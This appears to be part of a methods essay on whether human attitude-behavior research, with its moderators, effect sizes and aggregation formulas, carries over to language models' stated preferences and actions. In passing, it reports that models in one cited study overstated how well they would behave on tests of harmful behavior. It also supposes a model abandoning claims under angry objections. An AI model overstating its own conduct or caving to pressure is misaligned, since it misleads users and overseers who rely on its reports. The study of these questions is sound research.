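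The direction of that gap is one of the easiest things to compare between people and models. Most people who break with their intentions say they will do something good and then don't. In a 1965 study by Linn that Ajzen and colleagues describe, white female students said whether they would release photographs of themselves with a Black man to help improve race relations. Those who were unwilling later signed very few releases, but only about half of the highly willing followed through. In the exercise studies, 78% intended to exercise and 44% did, so inclined abstainers outnumber disinclined actors by 34 percentage points. Blandfort and Pawar's models also erred in the flattering direction on the tests of harmful behavior.

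The table below gives the closest model design for each measure and what researchers can compare.

| Measure | What varies in the human study | Nearest model design | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trait score | People | Several models with the same questionnaire | Neither, without evidence that the items work alike |
| Correlation across people | People | Many models, one pair of scores each | Direction; the number only if spread and reliability are similar |
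| Correlation across one person's options | Options | One model with the same options | Direction; the number only if the options and the ways of scoring them match |
| Experimental effect, d | People within each group | Many models, with and without the treatment | Direction; the number only if spread and reliability are similar |
| Experimental effect, d | People within each group | Repeated runs of one model, with and without the treatment | Direction only |
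| Behavior change per point of attitude change | Group averages, before and after or with and without the treatment | One model, with and without the treatment | The number, if the items and the behavior are the same |
| Share of intenders who act | People, usually once each | One model across many requests | The number, for similar acts and alongside the share of non-intenders who act |
| Match corrected for chance, κ | People, usually once each | One model across many requests | Direction only |
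| Average gap between stated and actual rates | People, usually once each | One model across many requests | Direction; the number for similar acts |

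## Which moderators of human consistency carry over

Attitudes predict behavior better for some people, attitudes and situations than for others. Psychologists study the moderators behind these differences partly to learn when they can rely on a questionnaire, and anyone who wants to rely on a language model's statements also needs to know when they can. But most of the human evidence comes from comparing people, and some moderators can't vary within a single model.

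### The size of a moderator

Researchers express the difference between two correlations as Cohen's q. They convert each correlation to z, as they would for a confidence interval, and subtract:

q = z₁ − z₂

Kraus found a mean q of .39 for five properties of attitudes: certainty, stability over time, accessibility (how easily the attitude comes to mind), direct experience with its object, and agreement between feelings and beliefs about the object. If attitudes and behavior correlate at .20 among people who are unsure of their attitude, z is .203. Adding .39 gives .593, or a correlation of about .53 among people who are sure. Kraus's overall mean lies halfway between the two on the z scale. Starting from .60, the same q raises the correlation only to .79, because the same difference in z corresponds to a smaller difference in correlation as correlations approach 1.

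Finding a moderator takes much more data than finding a correlation. With n₁ and n₂ units in the two groups, the standard error of q is √[1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3)]. An 80% chance of detecting a q of .39 requires about 107 units in each group. If Contreras split his 25 models into groups of 12 and 13, the standard error would be .46, which is larger than the effect. But researchers can easily ask one model about 214 topics, so moderators that vary from one attitude to another are much easier to test.

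| What the moderator describes | Examples | What human studies usually compare | Design for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measurement | Specific questions, many acts | Different measures, across people | Different measures, across options, situations or models |
| The attitude | Certainty, stability, accessibility | People with stronger and weaker attitudes | One model with many attitudes, some stronger than others |
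| The situation | Social pressure, difficulty | Studies of different behaviors | One model with many attitudes, under weak and strong pressure |
| The person | Self-monitoring, being a student | Different kinds of people | Many models or many personas |

### Matching the question to the act

Any act has a target, an action, a context and a time, such as giving money to a church at a service next Sunday. In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) reviewed the research and concluded that attitudes are strongly related to behavior only if the two measures match in at least the target and the action. Two studies that Ajzen and colleagues describe show how much this may matter. Ostrom used attitudes toward the church to predict acts such as donating and attending, and the median correlation was .19. Kothandapani used attitudes toward using birth control to predict its use, and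 the median was .68. Some of this difference could come from the studies' different topics, but other researchers, including Davidson and Jaccard (1979), have also found stronger relations with matching measures.

General attitudes predict specific behaviors poorly partly because people express the same attitude in different ways. Two people may like the church equally, but one gives money while the other organizes the picnic. A researcher could tell them apart by asking about giving money, but not by asking how much they like the church. The same could apply to language models, since a model that is cautious about medical advice may still take the risk of turning over all the cards in a gambling task.

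Kocielnik and colleagues compared their task-specific statements with general ones such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious". When the questionnaire and the task were in one conversation, the specific statements correlated with behavior at .40 on average across three tasks. The general traits correlated significantly with behavior in only three of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, and only one of those correlations had the expected sign.

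The .40 correlation is close to the human figure of about .47 cited for intentions, but it describes runs of one model that could see its own answers. The advantage of matching the statement to the behavior could come from the model imitating text in the conversation, since a statement about flipping cards carefully gives it more to imitate in a card game than a statement about being cautious.

Blandfort and Pawar kept the questions and the behavior apart, and their models also made better forecasts when they saw the exact test questions. The improvement resembles the benefit of matching in people, but it extended to forecasts about AI agents in general. That couldn't happen in most human studies, because they compare people on one behavior at a time, and knowing how people in general behave doesn't help predict who will donate more than whom. So when a more specific question raises a correlation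 across people, it has revealed something about the individuals, whereas the exact questions in Blandfort and Pawar's design may only have revealed which situations are difficult for every model.

A comparison between models would be closer to the human studies. Contreras compared self-reported verbosity with several counts across 25 models, though he didn't vary how specific his questions were. The self-report scores correlated at .35 with the number of offers to continue and at .26 with the number of disclaimers, both of which his items mention. The correlation with word count, which matches the items least, was weaker. Ajzen and Fishbein would expect this order, but with so few models it could easily be chance.

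### Averaging over many acts

General attitudes can also predict general patterns of behavior. In Fishbein and Ajzen's 1974 study of religion, people reported which of 100 religious acts they performed. Their attitudes toward religion typically predicted single acts poorly, but correlated at .61 to .71 with an index of all 100.

Part of this follows from arithmetic. Suppose an attitude correlates at r with each of k acts, and any two acts correlate at c. With all scores standardized, the covariance between the attitude and the sum of the acts is kr. The variance of the sum is k + k(k − 1)c, from k variances and k(k − 1) covariances. Dividing the covariance by the square root of this variance gives:

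r_k = r√k / √[1 + (k − 1)c]

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the same sum, if what the acts have in common counts as signal and everything else as error:

reliability of k acts = kc / [1 + (k − 1)c]

The attitude's correlation with the sum of k acts, r_k, is r multiplied by √(reliability of k acts / c), where r is each act's correlation with the attitude and c is the acts' correlation with each other. If r is .15 and c is .05, the attitude correlates at .39 with the sum of 10 acts and at .61 with the sum of 100. Adding more acts cannot raise the correlation above .15/√.05, or .67.

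The derivation holds for any kind of data point, including people, models, and the options that one model chooses among. The sizes of r and c, however, depend on the unit. Two acts may correlate across models without correlating across the situations that one model encounters. If r is zero, r_k is zero for any number of acts, so averaging can't produce a correlation between independent runs.

More reliable ratings should also strengthen correlations that have the wrong sign. In Contreras's study, people's ratings of verbosity have a reliability of about .32. Collecting enough ratings to double the amount of information would raise the reliability to .48 and the expected correlation with self-reports from .40 to .49. For guardedness, where the reliability is .62, the same increase in information would move the expected correlation from −.14 to −.16.

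Averaging over different acts measures a trait such as caution better than averaging over repetitions of one act. A hundred rounds of one card game give a precise measure of how a model plays that game. But if a habit of choosing round numbers also affects its play, that effect is in every round and doesn't average out. Averaging over a hundred different risky tasks would dilute it. Researchers have to use their judgment to choose tasks that represent the domain, because there is no formula for doing so.

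Combining acts also sometimes raises the correlation more than the formula predicts. In a 1982 study by Sivacek and Crano, students' attitudes toward a proposed exam correlated at .34 to .43 with three acts of protest (signing a petition, volunteering to help, and the number of hours they pledged), and at .60 with a scale made from all three. A simple sum of the acts would reach .60 only if their average correlation with each other were between .07 and .17. That seems too low, because students who didn't volunteer presumably pledged no hours. The way the researchers built the scale may explain some of the difference.

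Researchers studying a single model should average several acts for each option, because averaging across options too would leave only one data point. For example, they could combine how the model advises users about a charity, how often it refuses to help with that charity, and how warmly it describes it, then correlate this index with the model's preferences across 50 charities.

Kraus also found higher correlations in studies where people reported their own behavior. This is probably partly because the same errors affect both measures, for instance when a person wants to look good on both. Shared errors raise the correlation between any two measures, whatever the unit of analysis, so they may also explain part of the strong correlation between models' preferences and donation advice.

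### Attitudes that last

Most of what psychologists know about certainty, stability and accessibility comes from comparing people whose attitudes differ in these respects. *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) pooled 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants. It included only studies in which people formed an attitude toward something new to them, such as a type of puzzle or a proposed university exam, and later had a chance to act on it. This removes the influence of past behavior, which can produce both a strong attitude and more of the same behavior. The average correlation between attitude and later behavior was .52.

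Each data point in the analysis is one condition, and its correlation describes differences between people. The analysis tested the moderators by comparing conditions both across different studies and within the same research report.

| Moderator | Across studies | Within reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Stronger correlations | Stronger correlations |
| Accessibility | No clear effect | Stronger correlations |
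| Confidence | No clear effect | Stronger correlations |
| Direct experience | Weaker correlations | Stronger correlations |

The reversal for direct experience resembles the typing example. Across studies, attitudes correlated with behavior at .41 when people had direct experience and at .52 when they didn't. But the studies also differed in other ways, including how relevant the attitude was to the behavior and whether people had information on both sides of the issue. When Glasman and Albarracín controlled for such differences, direct experience strengthened the relation. A moderator's effect can therefore have a different sign between studies than within them, and the same could happen when researchers compare models from different companies.

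Of the moderators studied in people, attitude stability has the strongest support, but it has to mean something different for a model. People's attitudes can change in the weeks between a questionnaire and an act, whereas a model's answers vary between runs and prompts even though the model stays the same. Researchers could still test whether one model's statements predict its behavior better on topics where its answers hardly vary.

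The second study in *Attitude stability as a moderator* (Conner, van Harreveld and Norman, 2022) is a human precedent for comparisons within a language model. It surveyed 281 people three times, about a month apart, on 14 health behaviors, including flossing, wearing a bicycle helmet and binge drinking. The analysis compared behaviors within each person, such as whether someone who likes flossing more than exercise also flosses more than they exercise. Attitudes that had changed less predicted later behavior better. The slope relating attitude to behavior rose from .67 at low stability to 1.36 at high stability for judgments of how harmful or beneficial a behavior is, and from .40 to .86 for judgments of how pleasant it is.

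The effects were weaker when Conner and colleagues measured stability over the month before the prediction instead of the same month. When they also controlled for past behavior and tested both kinds of judgment together, only the effect for pleasantness remained clear. More favorable judgments were also more stable, with a correlation of .47 between how beneficial people considered a behavior and how little that judgment changed. Someone who gives brushing their teeth the highest possible score cannot raise it later, and nearly everybody brushes their teeth. Some of the effect may therefore come from behaviors that almost everyone approves of and performs, which is again the problem of normative agreement.

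In a model, an apparent effect of attitude stability could also come entirely from measurement noise. Suppose a model's true attitudes correlate with its behavior at .60 on every topic, but a single answer has a reliability of .81 on some topics and .25 on others. The formula for unreliable scores gives observed correlations of .60 × √.81, or .54, on the first set of topics and .60 × √.25, or .30, on the second. The difference between them is a q of .29, and a researcher might conclude from it that the model acts only on its stable attitudes.

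Averaging 30 runs per question would test whether unreliability explains the difference between the correlations. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliabilities would rise to .99 and .91. If unreliability is the whole explanation, the correlations would rise to .60 and .57, and q would fall to .04. If q stays large, the unstable attitudes do predict the model's behavior less well.

There is a hint that stability matters for models too. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) collected ten long answers from each model to questions about values and measured how well the values they expressed agreed. The answers agreed better on everyday moral dilemmas than on subjects such as technology, crime and politics. One model, olmo-7b, gave long answers that agreed poorly with each other, and the paper suggests that this may explain why they also matched its short answers poorly. But both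 kinds of answer are statements rather than behavior, and noise alone in the ten long answers would produce the same pattern.

### Certainty, experience and what comes to mind

Researchers could measure a model's certainty by asking the model how certain it is, or by counting how often it picks the same option. Mahajan and colleagues came close to testing the second measure when they allowed neutral answers to abstract questions about values, which removed comparisons where a model had no firm view. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation then rose by a q of about .66. We would expect this rise if certainty moderates consistency, but removing arbitrary answers also reduces noise, which could itself raise the correlation.

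Accessibility is harder to translate to models. Psychologists usually measure it by how fast people answer, on the theory that an attitude can guide behavior only if it comes to mind, but a model's speed depends on its hardware and the length of its answer. Putting the model's own statement into the conversation before it acts might be a closer equivalent, because repeatedly expressing an attitude also makes it more accessible in people. Kocielnik and colleagues found stronger relations for some tasks when the questionnaire was in the same conversation. But when Mahajan and colleagues put models' stated rankings into the system prompt, many models became less consistent, so having the statement available is not always enough.

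Researchers could study direct experience by copying a 1977 experiment by Regan and Fazio almost exactly. Some participants tried five types of puzzle, while others only read descriptions and saw solved examples. All of them then said how interesting they found each type and had 15 minutes to play with whichever they liked. Interest correlated with the two measures of behavior at .51 and .54 among those who had tried the puzzles, and at .22 and .20 among the others. As Cohen's q, these differences are .34 and .40.

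A model could try some tasks and read about others, rate them all, and then choose among them. With enough tasks, researchers could calculate the correlation between ratings and choices across tasks in one model. They would have to keep the experience in the conversation or train the model on it. They should also give a second model the same record to read. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, a different model made better use of a model's record than the model itself did, so an apparent effect of experience might only be an effect of the information in the record.

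People's attitudes also predict their behavior better when they have a personal stake. In Sivacek and Crano's study, attitudes correlated with the three-act scale at .53 among students whom the exam would affect least, and at .82 among those whom it would affect most. It isn't clear what would give a model a stake in an outcome, but the prizes that Zhou and Ackerman offered for better essays apparently didn't.

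### Pressure and difficulty

In *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?*, Wallace and colleagues analyzed 1,001 correlations to test whether circumstances can keep people from acting on their attitudes. The attitude-behavior correlation fell from .41 at average levels of social pressure and difficulty to .30 when both were one standard deviation above average. The difference is a q of about .13, a third of the average for Kraus's attitude moderators.

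Most of the evidence comes from comparing different behaviors, which differ in more than pressure and difficulty. Ajzen and colleagues give having an abortion as an example of a difficult behavior. It requires several acts, such as finding a provider, getting the money and taking time off work, as well as other people's help. An attitude toward abortion itself doesn't match any of these very well. Some of the apparent effect of difficulty may therefore come from a poor match between the attitude and the behavior.

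Pressure can also change behavior without weakening its relation to attitudes. For example, suppose five invented employees rate from 1 to 5 how much they like working late. The table shows how many evenings each of them works in a month when nobody asks them to, and then in two scenarios where their manager does.

| Employee | Attitude | Nobody asks | Manager asks, version A | Manager asks, version B |
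|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Pia | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Quinn | 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Rosa | 4 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Sam | 5 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Correlation with attitude | | .80 | .80 | .22 |

The manager raises the average from 3 evenings to 7 in both versions. In version A, everyone works four more evenings and the correlation stays at .80. In version B, the correlation falls to .22 because the employees now work late whether they like it or not. Only version B shows the kind of moderation that Wallace and colleagues studied.

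Someone who followed only Quinn would see 2 evenings become 6 or 7 and couldn't tell the versions apart. A study of one model with one fixed attitude has the same limitation. If a model says it values accuracy and gives in to 10% of polite objections but 60% of angry ones, anger has changed its behavior. The change matters to the model's users, but it doesn't show that pressure weakens the relation between attitudes and behavior, because the study includes only one attitude.

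To test that, researchers need to measure many attitudes in the same model. They could ask the model how strongly it holds each of several hundred claims, then dispute every claim politely in one conversation and angrily in another. If pressure works as it does in version B, opinion strength will predict which claims the model gives up less accurately when the objections are angry than when they are polite. Detecting an effect as small as a q of .13 would take about 1,000 claims for each kind of objection if the two sets were independent, and probably fewer if both used the same claims.

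Very strong pressure would also weaken the correlation through range restriction, for instance if a model gives in on 99% of claims. Researchers should therefore report each correlation together with how often the model gives in.

### Kinds of people and kinds of models

Self-monitoring is the tendency to watch for social cues about how to act. High self-monitors adjust to the company they are in, while low self-monitors are more likely to show what they think. Kraus found a mean q of .29 for self-monitoring, so if attitudes correlate with behavior at .20 among high self-monitors, the correlation would be about .46 among low self-monitors. This effect may depend on the circumstances, since in a 1982 study by Snyder and Kendzierski, self-monitoring made a difference only when people had been asked to think about their attitudes.

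A trait such as self-monitoring has a single value in a single model, so testing one model cannot show whether the trait moderates anything, however many runs or situations are used. To copy the human design, researchers would have to divide models into high and low self-monitors and calculate a correlation across the models in each group. They would need about 190 independent models per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of q = .29 between the two correlations.

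It would be more practical to calculate a correlation within each model, across a hundred or more options, and then check whether models with some property have higher correlations. Each model then contributes one fairly precise number. Mahajan and colleagues compared more and less capable models this way, and their result depended on which answers they allowed. But they compared how well models' preferences predict their own choices, whereas Kraus's q for self-monitoring concerns how well attitudes separate one person from another.

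Personas would make it easier to get a large sample, since researchers could write 200 characters who adapt to the people around them and 200 who don't. But as in other persona studies, the result would describe the characters and wouldn't test the ordinary assistant.

Kraus also found higher correlations in studies of non-students than in studies of students. A model has no equivalent of being a student, and being a student probably isn't what matters in people either. Students may have less settled attitudes or may resemble each other more. Researchers would need to know which explains the difference before looking for it in models, because they can study unsettled attitudes within one model but not similarity between participants.

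### Whether the mechanism could transfer

One argument for expecting human moderators to apply to models is that the theories behind them describe individuals. Ajzen and Fishbein's reasoned action approach holds that a person's behavior follows from that person's beliefs, attitudes and intentions, although researchers usually test it with correlations across people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Theory of Reasoned Action* (Schulze and Wittmann, 2003), for example, pooled 27 studies to estimate how strongly these parts are related and whether the relationships depend on how well the measures match. If a moderator works because of what happens in each individual, it should also appear in a model that decides in a similar way.

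According to Glasman and Albarracín, people can either retrieve an old attitude from memory or reconstruct it from what they know when the time comes to act. A reconstructed attitude will stay the same as long as the information behind it is one-sided. Someone who has heard only good things about a vaccine will favor it whichever of them comes to mind, but someone who has also heard bad things may favor it one day and hesitate another. In their analysis, attitudes correlated with behavior at .57 when the information was one-sided and at .43 when it was two-sided.

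Reconstruction seems the better analogy for a model, which has to produce its answer again from its training and the prompt in every new conversation. If so, a model's statements should predict its behavior better on subjects where its training text contained less disagreement.

The analogy is plausible, but as with preferences and donation advice, training could have produced the statements and the behavior separately. The human evidence is also weaker for the processes than for the moderators. Glasman and Albarracín had three conditions per analysis in their test of accessibility, and they advise caution about their analyses of the causal steps.

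Researchers could test reconstruction more directly by inventing several hundred charities and writing ten facts about each. Some charities, chosen at random, would have only good or only bad facts, and the others would have a mixture. The researchers would show the model five random facts about a charity and ask what it thinks of the charity. In a separate conversation, they would show it five facts, again chosen at random, and ask it to help a user decide where to donate. If the model reconstructs attitudes as people seem to, its first answer should predict its advice better for the one-sided charities, because both sets of facts would be good or both would be bad.

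The one-sided charities would also range from excellent to terrible, while the mixed ones would all be middling. This wider range alone would produce a higher correlation for the one-sided charities, so the researchers would have to vary the proportions of good and bad facts among the mixed charities until the two groups varied equally. They should also test whether the model's opinions of the one-sided charities are more stable and whether that stability accounts for the difference in prediction.

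Even a clear result would apply only to opinions that the model forms from a prompt. Researchers could test attitudes from training by training copies of a model on the same facts and repeating the test with only the charities' names in the prompt. Running the experiment on people, with enough charities to analyze each person separately, would show whether the process holds within individuals or only on average across them. In *It's Time to Do More Research on the Attitude-Behavior Relation*, Dai and Albarracin recommend that tests of hidden prejudice match the attitude and the behavior in action, target, context and level of detail. These experiments should do the same, because otherwise a weak correlation could mean that the model doesn't act on its opinions, or only that the researchers asked about the wrong thing.
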